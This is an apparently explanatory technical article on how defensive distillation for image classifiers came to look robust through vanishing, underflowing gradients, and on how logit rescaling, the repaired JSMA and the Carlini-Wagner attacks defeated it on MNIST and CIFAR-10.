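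For CIFAR-10, the figures in the paper's text and table differ. The text gives attack success rates of 89.9% without the defence and 16.76% at T = 20, while the table gives 87.89% and 18.23%. The text also gives 92.78% for the cap of 112 features, which the table lists for distillation at T = 1. Separate runs on different random images could produce such differences, but the paper does not explain them. They amount to a few percentage points and do not affect the overall trend.

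At T = 1, the second network trained on the first network's probabilities at the ordinary temperature, which helps separate the effect of the soft labels from that of the temperature. The attack success rate fell by only five points on MNIST and rose by five on CIFAR-10, so soft labels gave little or no protection without a higher temperature. The MNIST test is weak, however, because the networks there were about 99% confident and their soft labels at T = 1 hardly differed from ordinary labels.

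Papernot and colleagues also tried softening the labels more simply, assigning 0.9 to the correct class and 0.01 to each of the others. JSMA still succeeded in 86% of attempts on the MNIST network trained with these labels. They attribute distillation's better result to the information in a network's probabilities about which classes resemble each other. They do not specify the temperature at which they trained this network. If it was the ordinary temperature, the difference could equally come from the temperature.

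They mention that David Warde-Farley and Ian Goodfellow had tested the same kind of label smoothing and found that it partly resisted FGSM. They suggest that smoothing may stop an attack that needs little computation, such as FGSM, but not a more powerful iterative one, such as JSMA. If so, smoothing looked like a partial defence only because it had been tested against a weaker attack, and a distilled network that stops JSMA could also fail against a stronger one.

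### Accuracy and confidence

Distillation had little effect on accuracy on unmodified images, so a loss of accuracy does not explain the low attack success rates. On MNIST, accuracy fell by less than 1.28 percentage points at every temperature, and at T = 20 it was 99.05%. On CIFAR-10, it changed by at most 1.37 points and sometimes improved, reaching 81.39% at T = 20.

The distilled networks' confidence does not fit the argument about overconfidence. For each CIFAR-10 test image, Papernot and colleagues recorded the network's highest probability if it classified the image correctly and zero if it did not. The average rose from 71.85% for distillation at T = 1 to 81.06% at T = 20. Because wrong answers count as zero, dividing this average by the network's accuracy gives its average confidence in the images it classified correctly. At T = 20, accuracy was 81.39%, so that confidence was about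 99.6%, compared with roughly 89% at T = 1.

Training on soft labels at a high temperature produced a network that was almost certain of its correct answers when the temperature was set back to 1. The authors report this increase in confidence as a benefit but do not discuss how it fits with their claim that soft labels prevent overly confident predictions.

### The size of the gradients

To find out why JSMA failed, Papernot and colleagues computed the average size of the gradients it uses on each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Without distillation, the average was above 0.001 for 4,763 images and below 10⁻⁴⁰ for only 8. With distillation at T = 100, it was above 0.001 for only 172 images and below 10⁻⁴⁰ for 7,908.

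Papernot et al. report that distillation reduced the network's average derivatives by factors larger than 10³⁰, and take this as evidence that it makes the network smoother around each image. Their software used 32-bit numbers, which lose precision below about 10⁻³⁸ and cannot represent positive values below about 10⁻⁴⁵. Averages under 10⁻⁴⁰ are near the limit of this format, and many of the individual derivatives may have been rounded to exactly zero. Carlini and Wagner later traced the vanishing gradients to the distilled network's very large logits.

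An attack like JSMA can use a small gradient but not a zero one. JSMA compares pairs of pixels by their effects and chooses the best, which it could still do if all the effects were a thousand times smaller. If they are all zero, no pair raises the target's probability, so JSMA has no basis for choosing one. A zero gradient also describes the network only at the image itself, and the probabilities may change sharply a short distance away. This measurement therefore explains why JSMA failed, but it doesn't show that distillation moved adversarial examples further from the original images.

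### The average number of changed pixels

Papernot and colleagues also tried to estimate that distance, as an average minimal perturbation. For each image, they took the smallest number of values that JSMA changed across the nine targets, then averaged this over all 10,000 test images. In the paper's summary of results, distillation raises the average from 1.55% to 14.08% of the pixels on MNIST, and from 0.39% to 2.57% of the values on CIFAR-10. The detailed section gives 13.79% for MNIST at T = 20 and 2.56% for CIFAR-10 at T = 50, from which they calculate increases of 790% and 556%.

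The paper doesn't specify how failed searches count toward this average, but the original test of JSMA offers a precedent. In that test, Papernot and colleagues reported an average change of 4.02% of the pixels over successful attempts only and 4.44% over all attempts, counting each failure at the largest change the attack had made.

If they counted each failed attack at the perturbation limit, an attack that failed on every image would produce a robustness of 14.29% on MNIST, an increase of 822% over the undefended network. No network could score higher, whether its true minimal perturbation was 120 pixels or 700. The maximum on CIFAR-10 would be 3.65%. If they left failures out instead, the average for a distilled network would cover only the few images on which JSMA succeeded. Neither method yields an estimate of the average minimal perturbation.

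Later work nevertheless used the figure as a measure of how much an attacker must change an input. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, described it as an increase from 2% to 14% in the average number of pixels required to change the classification. Their short paper, posted on 14 July 2016, was also the first to break the defence, using a modified version of JSMA.

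### A second attack

Five days later, Papernot and McDaniel (2016) reported further tests of the defence, this time against FGSM, in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*. In their original paper, Papernot and colleagues had warned that distilled networks might still be vulnerable to L-BFGS, FGSM or other attacks, though they thought it likely that distillation would help against these as well.

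They used the same MNIST architecture and attacked all 10,000 test images using FGSM with ε = 0.3. The attack succeeded on 88.03% of the images on the undefended network. They then trained distilled networks at temperatures from 1 to 100, and at T = 100 the success rate was below 1.5%. FGSM changes nearly every pixel slightly, whereas the earlier attack changed a few pixels greatly and was tested on a hundredth as many images.

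The attack may have caused little of even the remaining 1.5%. The distilled MNIST network from the original paper mislabelled about 1% of the test images at T = 20 without any attack. If Papernot and McDaniel counted such errors as successes, FGSM had almost no effect. This would be expected if the gradients had vanished on MNIST as they had on CIFAR-10. The sign of a zero gradient is zero, so FGSM returns the image unchanged for any ε.

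FGSM was thus not a fully independent check. It uses the gradient of a loss computed from the softmax probabilities, and the JSMA variant in the main experiment used the gradients of those same probabilities. Both attacks can fail if the network makes these gradients unusable, even if adversarial examples remain close to every image.

The success rates show that distilled networks resisted these two attacks as Papernot and colleagues ran them. Concluding that the networks were robust also requires assuming that the attacks were about as good at finding adversarial examples on distilled networks as on ordinary ones. Papernot and colleagues stated this assumption, writing that existing attacks were designed to be approximately optimal whatever the model, and that it was unclear how an attacker could exploit knowledge of the distillation. But FGSM was built for speed and JSMA uses a greedy search.

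Their threat model also included an attacker who trains a substitute network and transfers adversarial examples from it. Such an attacker needs no gradients from the distilled network, but in both sets of experiments the attacks operated directly on the network under test.

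## Why the older attacks failed on distilled networks

On distilled networks, most of the gradients that the four early attacks rely on came out as zero, although adversarial examples still existed near the images. Papernot, McDaniel, Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the term "gradient masking" for this kind of failure in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), applying it to defences that produce a model without useful gradients.

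A nearest-neighbour classifier, for example, gives each image the label of the most similar training image. A slight change to the pixels usually leaves that label unchanged, so an attack has no gradient to follow. An attacker can still build a smoothed version of the classifier, attack that, and use the resulting images against the original.

*Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018) extends the term "gradient masking" to any defence that makes gradients useless, intentionally or not, for instance by making them too small, too noisy or point in the wrong direction. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) treats masking as a matter of degree. This fits distillation, which reduced the gradients to almost nothing for most CIFAR-10 test images but not all.

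Small gradients alone don't prove gradient masking, because a robust model, with no adversarial examples near its inputs, could also have small gradients. Showing that distillation fails therefore requires explaining why the gradients vanished and finding actual adversarial examples.

### How a high temperature enlarges the logits

Training changes the logits, so it is wrong to treat them as fixed when arguing that the factor 1/T makes a network less sensitive to its input. At temperature T the softmax depends only on the logits divided by T, so a network whose logits are T times larger produces the same probabilities, and has the same loss, as an ordinary network at temperature 1.

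Training lowers the loss, so it increases the logits until they make up for the temperature. An ordinary network with logits 10, 5 and 0 gives the first class a probability of 0.993. To reach the same probability at T = 100, a network needs logits of 1,000, 500 and 0. These logits change 100 times faster with the pixels, which cancels the factor 1/T. At its training temperature, such a network is therefore just as sensitive as the ordinary one, so there is no reduced sensitivity to carry over when the temperature drops.

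The logits stay at 1,000, 500 and 0 when the defender resets the temperature to 1. The probability of the second class falls from 0.007 to e⁻⁵⁰⁰, or about 10⁻²¹⁷, and the probability of the first rises to almost exactly 1. This explains the very high confidence that Papernot and colleagues measured in their distilled networks.

Carlini and Wagner found that on MNIST, the L1 norm of the logits (the sum of their absolute values) averaged 5.8 on an ordinary network and 482, or 83 times as much, on a network distilled at T = 100. The standard deviations were 6.4 and 457. *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn* (Katzir and Elovici, 2019) reports logits roughly 15 times larger at T = 30. Both increases are smaller than T but large enough to have the same effect.

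If the larger logits stop the attacks, the soft labels and the second network should be unnecessary. Katzir and Elovici tested this by training a single network at a high temperature and then setting the temperature to 1. They report that its accuracy and resistance to attack matched those of full defensive distillation on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but give no figures. The original experiments fit this result, since soft labels without a high temperature had given little or no protection.

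### When a gradient becomes exactly zero

In a two-class problem, if an ordinary network's top logit for an image is 8 higher than the other, the other class has a probability of about e⁻⁸, or 3.4 × 10⁻⁴. If distillation at T = 100 makes the logits 100 times larger, the gap grows to 800 and that probability falls to e⁻⁸⁰⁰, about 10⁻³⁴⁷.

The smallest positive number in the 32-bit format is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores this probability as zero, an error known as underflow. The derivatives of both probabilities also become zero, because each is proportional to the rival class's probability. For this image, the 64-bit format would also store the probability as zero, since its smallest positive number is about 5 × 10⁻³²⁴.

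In 32-bit arithmetic, the rival class's probability rounds to zero when the logit gap exceeds about 104. At T = 100, this corresponds to a gap of only 1.04 in an ordinary network, which would give its top class a probability of 74%. Distillation can therefore remove the gradient even for images that an ordinary network classifies with only moderate confidence.

JSMA can fail at smaller gaps because it scores a pair of pixels by multiplying two derivatives, α and β. At a gap of roughly 50, each can be around 10⁻²³, which makes their product too small to represent. A gap of 8 grows to 80 at T = 10, which may partly explain why JSMA's success rate on MNIST had already fallen to 6.78% at that temperature.

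Carlini and Wagner report that two other early attacks, L-BFGS and DeepFool, also fail on distilled networks because the gradient of the softmax output is almost always zero. DeepFool would avoid this problem if it used the logits instead, because a common factor of the distillation temperature T cancels from the ratio it uses to estimate distances.

### Dividing the logits by T

Carlini and Wagner restored the gradients by dividing the distilled network's logits by T before the softmax:

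F̂(x) = softmax(z(x) / T)

In the example, the gap of 800 becomes 8 again and the rival's probability returns to 3.4 × 10⁻⁴. The attacker makes this change only in a private copy of the network, to compute gradients.

This division doesn't change the label of any image, so the network has the same adversarial examples with and without it. For any choice of distance, the minimal perturbation d*(x) is also unchanged. An adversarial example that the attacker finds on the private copy also works on the deployed network.

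The same argument applies when the defender lowers the temperature from 100 to 1 after training. This change cannot move any adversarial example further from the original image. If an attack succeeds more often on the same trained network at one temperature than at another, the difference comes entirely from the attack.

A distilled network and an ordinary network come from different training runs, however, so their decision boundaries differ. The invariance argument rules out the final temperature change as a source of robustness, but training on soft labels could still have moved the boundaries further from the images. Testing this requires attacks that work on both networks.

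Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, showed the effect of logit scale on a CIFAR-10 model with a different defence. They ran 100 steps of projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small gradient steps and keeps the image within the perturbation budget, on each of 1,000 images with an L∞ budget of 0.031. They attacked the model with its original logits and then with the logits divided by 10, 100 and 1,000. With the original logits, almost every entry of the gradient was zero and the attack was ineffective. Dividing the logits restored the gradients and gave a much lower robust accuracy, although it does not change the labels the model assigns.

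A single divisor is not ideal for every image, because the gap between the top two logits varies. In *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) derive a bound on the relative rounding error in the gradient as a function of this gap. Their method rescales the logits separately for each image and step so that the gap takes a chosen value. For an untargeted attack on a two-class problem, their formula gives the smallest error bound at a gap of about 1.28. They report that their method beats several other attack losses on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

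### Untargeted and targeted losses

At temperature 1, the derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to each logit is F(x)ᵢ − Yᵢ, the factor that already appeared in the input gradient. In an untargeted attack Y is 1 for the correct class, and in a targeted attack it is 1 for the target. For the two-class example, the derivatives are:

| Loss and logit | Ordinary network, gap 8 | Distilled network, gap 800, exact | Distilled network, gap 800, 32-bit |
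|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, correct class | −0.00034 | about −10⁻³⁴⁷ | 0 |
| Untargeted, rival class | 0.00034 | about 10⁻³⁴⁷ | 0 |
| Targeted, correct class | 0.99966 | almost 1 | 1 |
| Targeted, rival class | −0.99966 | almost −1 | −1 |

When a network is confident and correct, the untargeted loss is close to its minimum of zero, so its gradient is tiny and can underflow. The targeted loss still has a large gradient, because the network gives the target class almost no probability, which makes the loss very high.

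Rounding distorts the untargeted gradient before underflow reduces it to zero. Once the correct class's logit exceeds the rival's by more than about 17, the 32-bit format stores the correct class's probability as exactly 1, so the derivative for that class becomes zero. The rival's derivative stays nonzero up to a gap of about 104. Between these two values, the computed gradient still pushes the image towards the rival class but no longer away from the correct one, so the resulting step may be poor.

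The targeted gradient survives only if the program computes the loss in a numerically stable way. The stable formula works directly from the logits:

loss(x, t) = (z_max − z_t) + log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ − z_max)

Here t is the target and z_max is the largest logit. For a gap of 800, the loss is 800, and its derivatives are 1 with respect to z_max and −1 with respect to the target's logit. A program that computes the probabilities first will store the target's probability as zero and then take the logarithm of zero. The result is infinite and its gradient is undefined. If the program replaces zero with a small constant to avoid this, the loss no longer changes with the pixels, so its gradient is zero.

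Two researchers could therefore run the same targeted attack on the same distilled network and get opposite results. Carlini and Wagner found that L-BFGS and a targeted version of FGSM failed on distilled networks, although both compute the loss for the target class. They attribute the failures to probabilities and gradients that round to zero, which fits a numerically unstable calculation. They also note that L-BFGS works if the attacker divides the logits by T or uses Carlini and Wagner's logit-based loss.

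### Do simple targeted attacks defeat distillation?

Later experiments with targeted FGSM matched the stable formula's prediction. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, tested networks distilled at T = 50 on MNIST and two other image datasets. Untargeted FGSM failed on two of the three datasets because the "adversarial" images it produced were usually identical to the originals. The exception was SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. The networks may have been less certain about these photographs, which would make underflow less common, but Ross and Doshi-Velez did not test this.

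They then used targeted FGSM to turn each digit into the next one. The gradients no longer vanished, and the distilled networks were about as vulnerable as the others. For MNIST, they also compared how fast the logarithms of the probabilities changed with the pixels. For the wrong classes, these gradients were larger on the distilled network than on any other network they tested, including the undefended one. The increase in the logits should make these gradients larger, whereas under the original argument for distillation they should be smaller.

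Katzir and Elovici tried to explain the difference between untargeted and targeted attacks. They reduced MNIST to two randomly chosen digits, distilled a network at T = 30 and plotted its two logits before and after each attack. They do not report success rates, but in their plots most images kept the correct label under untargeted FGSM and lost it under targeted FGSM. An iterative version of FGSM showed the same pattern. They conclude that distillation is highly effective against untargeted attacks but inherently unsuitable against targeted ones.

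Their own equations do not support this conclusion. With two classes, the gradient of the untargeted loss is

F(x)_rival · (∇ₓ z_rival − ∇ₓ z_correct)

and untargeted FGSM adds a step in the direction of its sign. The gradient of the targeted loss is

F(x)_correct · (∇ₓ z_correct − ∇ₓ z_rival)

and targeted FGSM subtracts a step in the direction of its sign. The probabilities in front are positive and do not affect the sign, so in exact arithmetic both attacks move every pixel in the same direction by the same amount. Katzir and Elovici expected the two attacks to be equivalent on this problem and were surprised when they were not. Only the computer's limited precision can separate them, since it turns F(x)_rival into zero and F(x)_correct into one.

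Untargeted FGSM therefore fails because of a fault in the calculation, not because the network is harder to fool. An attacker who will accept any wrong label can also run a targeted attack.

Katzir and Elovici add that distillation typically makes the targeted gradient several orders of magnitude larger. In the table, the derivative with respect to the target's logit is close to −1 on both networks. The gradient with respect to the pixels grows with the logits, by a factor of up to about T, but FGSM uses only its sign.

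JSMA is a targeted attack that fails on distilled networks, and they treat it as an exception. They explain it by dividing the attack into a targeted part and an untargeted part, of which distillation blocks the second. But the version of JSMA that the defence's authors used differentiates the target's probability, whereas cross-entropy differentiates its logarithm. The two derivatives are related by

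∇ₓ F(x)_t = F(x)_t · ∇ₓ log F(x)_t

If the target class has probability 10⁻³⁴⁷, the gradient of that probability underflows even though the gradient of its logarithm is large. The same underflow explains why the targeted part of JSMA also fails.

Their broadest claim is that a defence can block targeted attacks only by making a network unable to learn, because attacks and training use the same loss gradients. But a large gradient only gives the attacker a direction, and the label may not change within the allowed perturbation. Training and attacks also use different gradients, since training follows the gradient with respect to the parameters and an attack follows the gradient with respect to the pixels. So a network can learn normally and still require larger perturbations. Croce and Hein describe adversarial training, which trains a network on adversarial examples, as one of the few approaches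 that attacks had not defeated by 2020.

These experiments still show that a simple attack could break defensive distillation. Targeted FGSM, which predates the Carlini-Wagner attacks, gets past the masked gradients when used with a stable loss.

### Why JSMA also fails on the logits

An attacker can avoid underflow by taking derivatives at the logits, as the original version of JSMA did. Carlini and Wagner found that this version also fails on distilled networks, because it gives the other classes equal weight when it adds up a pixel's effects on their logits.

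These logits do not affect the label equally. Lowering the largest logit from 10 to 0 changes the probabilities greatly, but raising the smallest from −100 to −90 still leaves its class with practically no chance of becoming the label. Carlini and Wagner give the example of a pixel that raises the target's logit by 10 and the least likely class's logit by 15. Changing this pixel would help the attacker, but JSMA rejects the pixel because the total for the other classes goes up.

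This explains why JSMA can miss adversarial examples on any network, and Carlini and Wagner remark that its success on ordinary networks is perhaps surprising. They argue that distillation magnifies the problem by making the logits T times larger, but a uniform increase cannot have this effect. If every logit is T times larger, so are α and β for every pair of pixels. Their signs stay the same and every score −α·β grows by a factor of T², so JSMA chooses the same pairs as before.

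Distillation must therefore have changed the logits in some less uniform way, perhaps by making those of the unlikely classes respond more strongly to the pixels relative to the others. Carlini and Wagner report only the overall size of the logits, which is not enough to confirm this. Why JSMA fails more often on the logits of distilled networks is therefore less certain than why it fails on their probabilities.

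### The repaired JSMA

Carlini and Wagner combined these observations in their short paper of July 2016. They trained networks with the same nine-layer architecture on MNIST, using a slightly lower learning rate. The ordinary network was 99.4% accurate and the network distilled at T = 100 was 99.1% accurate. They then made three changes to JSMA:

- They took derivatives of the softmax probabilities, so that unlikely classes would have little influence.
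- They divided the logits by T before the softmax, so that these derivatives would not vanish.
- They scored pixels by α − β in place of −α·β, and chose one pixel at a time in place of a pair.

The third change should matter little. The probabilities always add up to 1, so whatever the target gains, the other classes lose, and β = −α. The new score therefore equals 2α, and the attack picks the pixel that raises the target's probability fastest. The old score equals α², which ranks the pixels that help the target in the same order. The best pair also consists of the two best single pixels, which is why Carlini and Wagner could drop the search over pairs without losing accuracy. They report that the new score worked slightly better. Since the ranking is the same in theory, the improvement probably came from rounding or from the tests on the signs of α and β, which the new formula omits.

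The modified attack reached its target in 96.4% of attempts on the distilled network, changing 36.4 pixels on average. The success rate reported for the original experiments was 0.45% at the same temperature and the same limit of 112 changed pixels. The paper gives the average change as 4.7% of 768 pixels, but MNIST images have 784 pixels, so the correct share is 4.6%. Carlini and Wagner also report that the attack worked at other temperatures from 1 to 100, but they don't list the success rates.

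These adversarial examples show that distillation had masked the gradients. The attack divides the logits only while searching for the examples, and the unmodified distilled network mislabels them. *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017), by the researchers who proposed the defence, also attributes the defence's failure to gradient masking, and says that masking destroys the gradients that FGSM and JSMA need without reducing the model's error.

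On an undistilled network, the same modified attack succeeded in 86% of attempts and changed 45 pixels on average. Taken at face value, these results mean that distillation made the network easier to attack. Carlini and Wagner caution that the comparison is not entirely fair, because they had adapted the attack to distilled networks. They do not state how many images they used, or whether they divided the undistilled network's logits by anything.

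A fairer comparison uses the best version of JSMA for each network. In two experiments on undefended MNIST networks, the original attack succeeded in 96% to 97% of attempts, and in one of them it changed 32 pixels on average. The modified attack did about as well on the distilled network, succeeding in 96.4% of attempts and changing 36.4 pixels on average. Because the networks and images differed, distillation may still have added a small amount of robustness, but these results rule out the large increase originally reported.

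### An unexplained result for FGSM

Dividing the logits by T did not make every attack work. Carlini and Wagner report that distillation "still remains effective" against FGSM after the division, and that they could not explain why. They give no success rate. They cite tests by Papernot and McDaniel, who do not mention dividing the logits, so it is unclear how badly FGSM failed after the division.

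Underflow is an unlikely explanation, since the division brings a gap of 800 back to 8. The division also changes the direction of an untargeted step when there are more than two classes. Suppose the correct class leads one rival by 800 and another by 900. Before the division, an exact gradient would give the first rival e¹⁰⁰ times the weight of the second, so the step would move almost entirely towards the first. After the division the ratio is only about 2.7, and the step moves partly towards both. This probably doesn't explain the failure either, because an ordinary network with gaps of 8 and 9 has the same ratio, and untargeted FGSM usually succeeded on the ordinary network that Papernot and McDaniel tested.

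FGSM's weakness may account for part of the result. Carlini and Wagner describe a targeted version, which missed a random target more than half the time even on their undefended MNIST network. FGSM also takes only one step, so it can fail if the logits curve more sharply on a distilled network and the gradient at the original image becomes less accurate further away. An iterative attack with the same divided logits would help test this because it recomputes the gradient as it moves, but Carlini and Wagner do not report such a test.

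In later experiments by Ross and Doshi-Velez, targeted FGSM worked on distilled networks without any division of the logits, which makes Carlini and Wagner's result harder to interpret. On a confident network, dividing the logits hardly changes the direction of a targeted step, because the correct class has a probability close to 1 with or without the division. If Carlini and Wagner also used a targeted attack, the two results conflict. The experiments differed in temperature, architecture and choice of target, any of which might explain the conflict.

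Later work on numerical errors by Croce and Hein and by Yu and colleagues does not resolve the conflict. It explains why rescaling the logits should help a gradient attack, which makes a failure after rescaling more puzzling. The repaired JSMA changes only a few pixels, so it could not settle whether distilled networks resist small changes to every pixel. Testing that in 2016 required a stronger attack for the L∞ distance.

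## How the Carlini-Wagner attacks search for the smallest change

In August 2016, a month after they repaired JSMA, Carlini and Wagner published three new targeted attacks, one each for the L2, L0 and L∞ distances. All three start from the definition of a minimal perturbation. Given an image x and a target label t, the attacker looks for the change δ that solves

minimise D(x, x + δ)

subject to C(x + δ) = t and 0 ≤ xᵢ + δᵢ ≤ 1 for every pixel value i

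D is the chosen distance and C(x + δ) is the label the network gives the altered image. The L-BFGS attack starts from the same problem and minimises a weighted sum of a distance and a penalty. Carlini and Wagner kept this general approach but compared several options for each part of the calculation.

### Replacing the label with a penalty

The penalty f is positive while the network gives some other label and falls to zero once it gives the target. The version that worked best measures how far the target's logit is behind the largest of the others:

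f(x′) = max( max{zᵢ : i ≠ t} − z_t , 0 )

The attack then minimises

D(x, x + δ) + c · f(x + δ)

A larger constant c makes the attack accept more distance in exchange for getting closer to the target label. L-BFGS multiplies the distance by its constant, so a larger c has the opposite effect there.

Suppose the target's logit is 5 behind at the original image and gains 4 for each unit of L2 distance in the best direction. The smallest sufficient change then has length 5/4 = 1.25. If the attack uses the squared L2 distance, a change of length s costs

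s² + c · max(5 − 4s, 0)

With c = 0.3, the objective is lowest at s = 0.6, where the target is still 2.6 behind, so the attack fails. At c = 0.625, the minimum moves to s = 1.25 and stays there for every larger c, because the penalty is already zero at that length and a longer change only adds distance.

In this simple case, any c above 0.625 gives the right answer. On a real network, the search takes finite steps across a curved function, and a large c makes the distance almost irrelevant to the first steps. The search then moves in the direction that reduces the penalty fastest, even if a shorter route to the target exists. Carlini and Wagner therefore look for the smallest c at which the attack succeeds.

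Carlini and Wagner checked this rule on MNIST with values of c from 0.01 to 100. Below 0.1 the attack rarely succeeded. Above 1 it always succeeded, but the changes grew larger. The smallest successful c gave a distance within 5% of the smallest found with any tested c for 70% of the attempts, and within 30% for 98%. The true minimum may be smaller still.

The attack finds this c by binary search, trying a smaller value after a success and a larger one after a failure. Halving the range twenty times narrows it by a factor of about a million.

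### The loss and the confidence margin

The finished L2 attack uses a slightly more general penalty:

f(x′) = max( max{zᵢ : i ≠ t} − z_t , −κ )

The confidence margin κ is the amount by which the target's logit must exceed every other logit before the penalty stops falling. Take the logits 10, 5 and 0 from the earlier example, with the third class as the target and κ = 0. The largest other logit is 10, so f = 10 − 0 = 10. Its gradient is

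∇ₓ f = ∇ₓ z₁ − ∇ₓ z₃

A step that lowers f lowers the first logit relative to the target's. The second logit doesn't affect f until it becomes the largest logit other than the target's.

If the search reaches an image with logits 4, 3 and 6, the network already gives the target label and the gap is −2. With κ = 0, the penalty is zero, so only the distance term remains and the search moves back towards the original image. With κ = 5, the penalty is −2 and can still fall, so the search continues until the target leads by 5. The network then misclassifies the image more confidently, but the image is further from the original. Carlini and Wagner set κ = 0 when they wanted the smallest change, and used larger values to make examples that transfer between networks.

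If the original logits are multiplied by 100, which is roughly what distillation at a high temperature does, they become 1,000, 500 and 0, and f becomes 1,000. The gradient is still ∇ₓ z₁ − ∇ₓ z₃, where z₃ is the target's logit. If the whole function has grown by a factor of 100, so has the gradient with respect to the pixels. But the target's softmax probability is now about e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, which a computer stores as zero.

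The search over c compensates for the change of scale. In the example with a gap of 5, the gap becomes 500 and the target gains 400 per unit of distance. The smallest sufficient change still has length 1.25, but the smallest successful c falls from 0.625 to 0.00625. *Feature Squeezing* (2017), which describes the attack while testing a different defence, also attributes the attack's success against defensive distillation to the logit loss.

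The loss only has this advantage if the attacker's program passes it the logits. Carlini (2016) tells users of *nn robust attacks*, the published code for the three attacks, to supply a model without its softmax layer. The L0 program, *l0_attack.py* (Carlini, 2016), also checks the model's outputs. If they all lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, they are likely to be probabilities, so the program stops with an error message. Users can override this check with an option whose name begins "I_KNOW_WHAT_I_AM_DOING". Without the check, someone could run the attack on probabilities, see it fail, and mistake the failure for robustness.

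The program also adds 0.01 to the gap between the logits because, with κ = 0, the formula reaches zero when the target's logit only ties with the highest other logit, and a tie does not guarantee the target label.

### Keeping pixel values valid

Every pixel value must stay between 0 and 1, and Carlini and Wagner compared three ways of ensuring this.

- **Projected gradient descent** takes an ordinary step and then moves any invalid value back to the nearest valid one. This can interfere with optimisers that carry momentum from one step to the next, because the image is no longer where the last step left it.
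- **Clipped gradient descent** lets the stored values go outside the range and clips them only when it computes the penalty. Once a stored value is well above 1, small changes to it no longer affect the clipped image, so the penalty has no gradient that could bring the value back.
- **Change of variables** writes each pixel value as a function of a new variable wᵢ that can take any value.

For the change of variables they use tanh, an S-shaped function whose values lie between −1 and 1:

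xᵢ + δᵢ = ½(tanh(wᵢ) + 1)

A wᵢ of 0 gives a pixel value of 0.5, a wᵢ of 2 gives 0.98, and a wᵢ of −20 gives almost exactly 0. The search can therefore change w freely without producing an invalid image.

Fully black and fully white pixels, which make up most of the pixels in MNIST images, correspond to infinite values of w. Carlini's L0 program therefore first shrinks each pixel value very slightly towards mid-grey, so that a black pixel starts at a w of about −7.6. There, its brightness changes about a million times more slowly with w than a mid-grey pixel's does.

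The attacks use Adam, a form of gradient descent that adjusts each variable's step according to the size of its recent gradients. This should help with such slow pixels. Carlini and Wagner found that Adam produced solutions of the same quality as plain gradient descent and gradient descent with momentum, but in far fewer steps.

### The complete L2 attack

With these choices, the L2 attack searches for the w that minimises

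‖½(tanh(w) + 1) − x‖₂² + c · f(½(tanh(w) + 1))

In the experiments used to choose the attack's design, Carlini and Wagner tried 20 values of c and ran 10,000 steps of Adam for each value, a total of 200,000 gradient calculations for each image and target. They report that Adam came within 5% of its final result in the first 1,000 steps 92% of the time, and that they ran all 10,000 for completeness.

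Gradient descent can still settle in a local minimum, where every small step raises the total even though a better solution exists elsewhere. The attack therefore also starts from several random points, drawn uniformly from a ball around the original image whose radius r is the distance to the closest adversarial example found so far. In 784 dimensions, nearly all of a ball's volume lies close to its surface, and half of the points will be more than 0.999r from the centre. The extra searches thus start about as far from the image as the best known example, but in other directions. The paper does not give the number of starting points.

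### Comparing seven losses

Carlini and Wagner tested seven penalties with each of the three methods for keeping pixels valid, on 1,000 random instances. They report the results for MNIST and say that the penalties came out in the same order on CIFAR-10. With the change of variables, the mean L2 distances were as follows, with the success rate in brackets wherever it was below 100%:

| Penalty | What it measures | Best case | Average case | Worst case |
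|---|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | Cross-entropy loss for the target | 2.46 | 4.35 | 7.76 |
| f₂ | Gap between the probabilities, stopping at 0 | 4.55 (80%) | 3.22 (44%) | 2.93 (18%) |
| f₃ | Smooth version of f₂ | 4.54 (77%) | 3.47 (44%) | 3.09 (17%) |
| f₄ | 0.5 minus the target's probability, stopping at 0 | 5.01 (86%) | 4.03 (55%) | 3.55 (24%) |
| f₅ | A logarithm involving the target's probability | 1.97 | 3.58 | 6.42 |
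| f₆ | Gap between the logits, stopping at 0 | 1.94 | 3.47 | 6.03 |
| f₇ | Smooth version of f₆ | 1.96 | 3.53 | 6.20 |

The mean distances for f₂, f₃ and f₄ include only successful attacks, which is why f₂'s worst-case mean is lower than f₆'s. In the best case, f₂ succeeded on 80% of the images, and its mean distance was more than twice that of f₆.

The penalties f₂ and f₆ have the same form, but f₂ uses probabilities and f₆ uses logits. To explain the effect of this difference, Carlini and Wagner examined the straight line from each of the first 1,000 test images of MNIST and CIFAR-10 to its adversarial example. The target class's logit rose almost linearly along this line, with a correlation above 0.9, so its probability followed an S-shaped curve that was almost flat near the original image and steep near the adversarial example.

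With logits 10, 5 and 0, the third class's probability rises at a rate of 0.000045 with respect to its own logit. When the third class ties with one other class and the remaining class is negligible, the rate is 0.25, about 5,500 times as high. No single value of c works well on both the flat and steep parts of such a curve. If c is small, the penalty is too weak to move the image away from its starting point. If c is large enough to start the search, the penalty overwhelms the distance term once the image reaches the steep part. Carlini and Wagner found that f₄ needed an average c of about a million, whereas values between 0.1 and 1 were enough for f₆.

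Carlini and Wagner apply the same argument to cross-entropy, where it fits less well because the gradient includes a division by the target's probability, which cancels the flatness. They call cross-entropy the worst of the seven penalties, but it succeeded on every image in their test, while f₂, f₃ and f₄ often failed. The table supports a narrower criticism, that cross-entropy needed changes 25% to 29% longer than f₆ did.

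Later studies suggest that this disadvantage depends partly on how the attacker uses the loss. *Perturbation Analysis of Gradient-based* (2020) compared the losses behind L-BFGS, an iterative version of FGSM and the Carlini-Wagner attacks on ImageNet. Cross-entropy was faster to optimise but limited the search to a more restricted space, and using only the sign of its gradient made the search worse. Yu and colleagues describe an earlier method, MIFPE, that kept cross-entropy but reduced its rounding errors, and reportedly outperformed the Carlini-Wagner loss against a range of defences.

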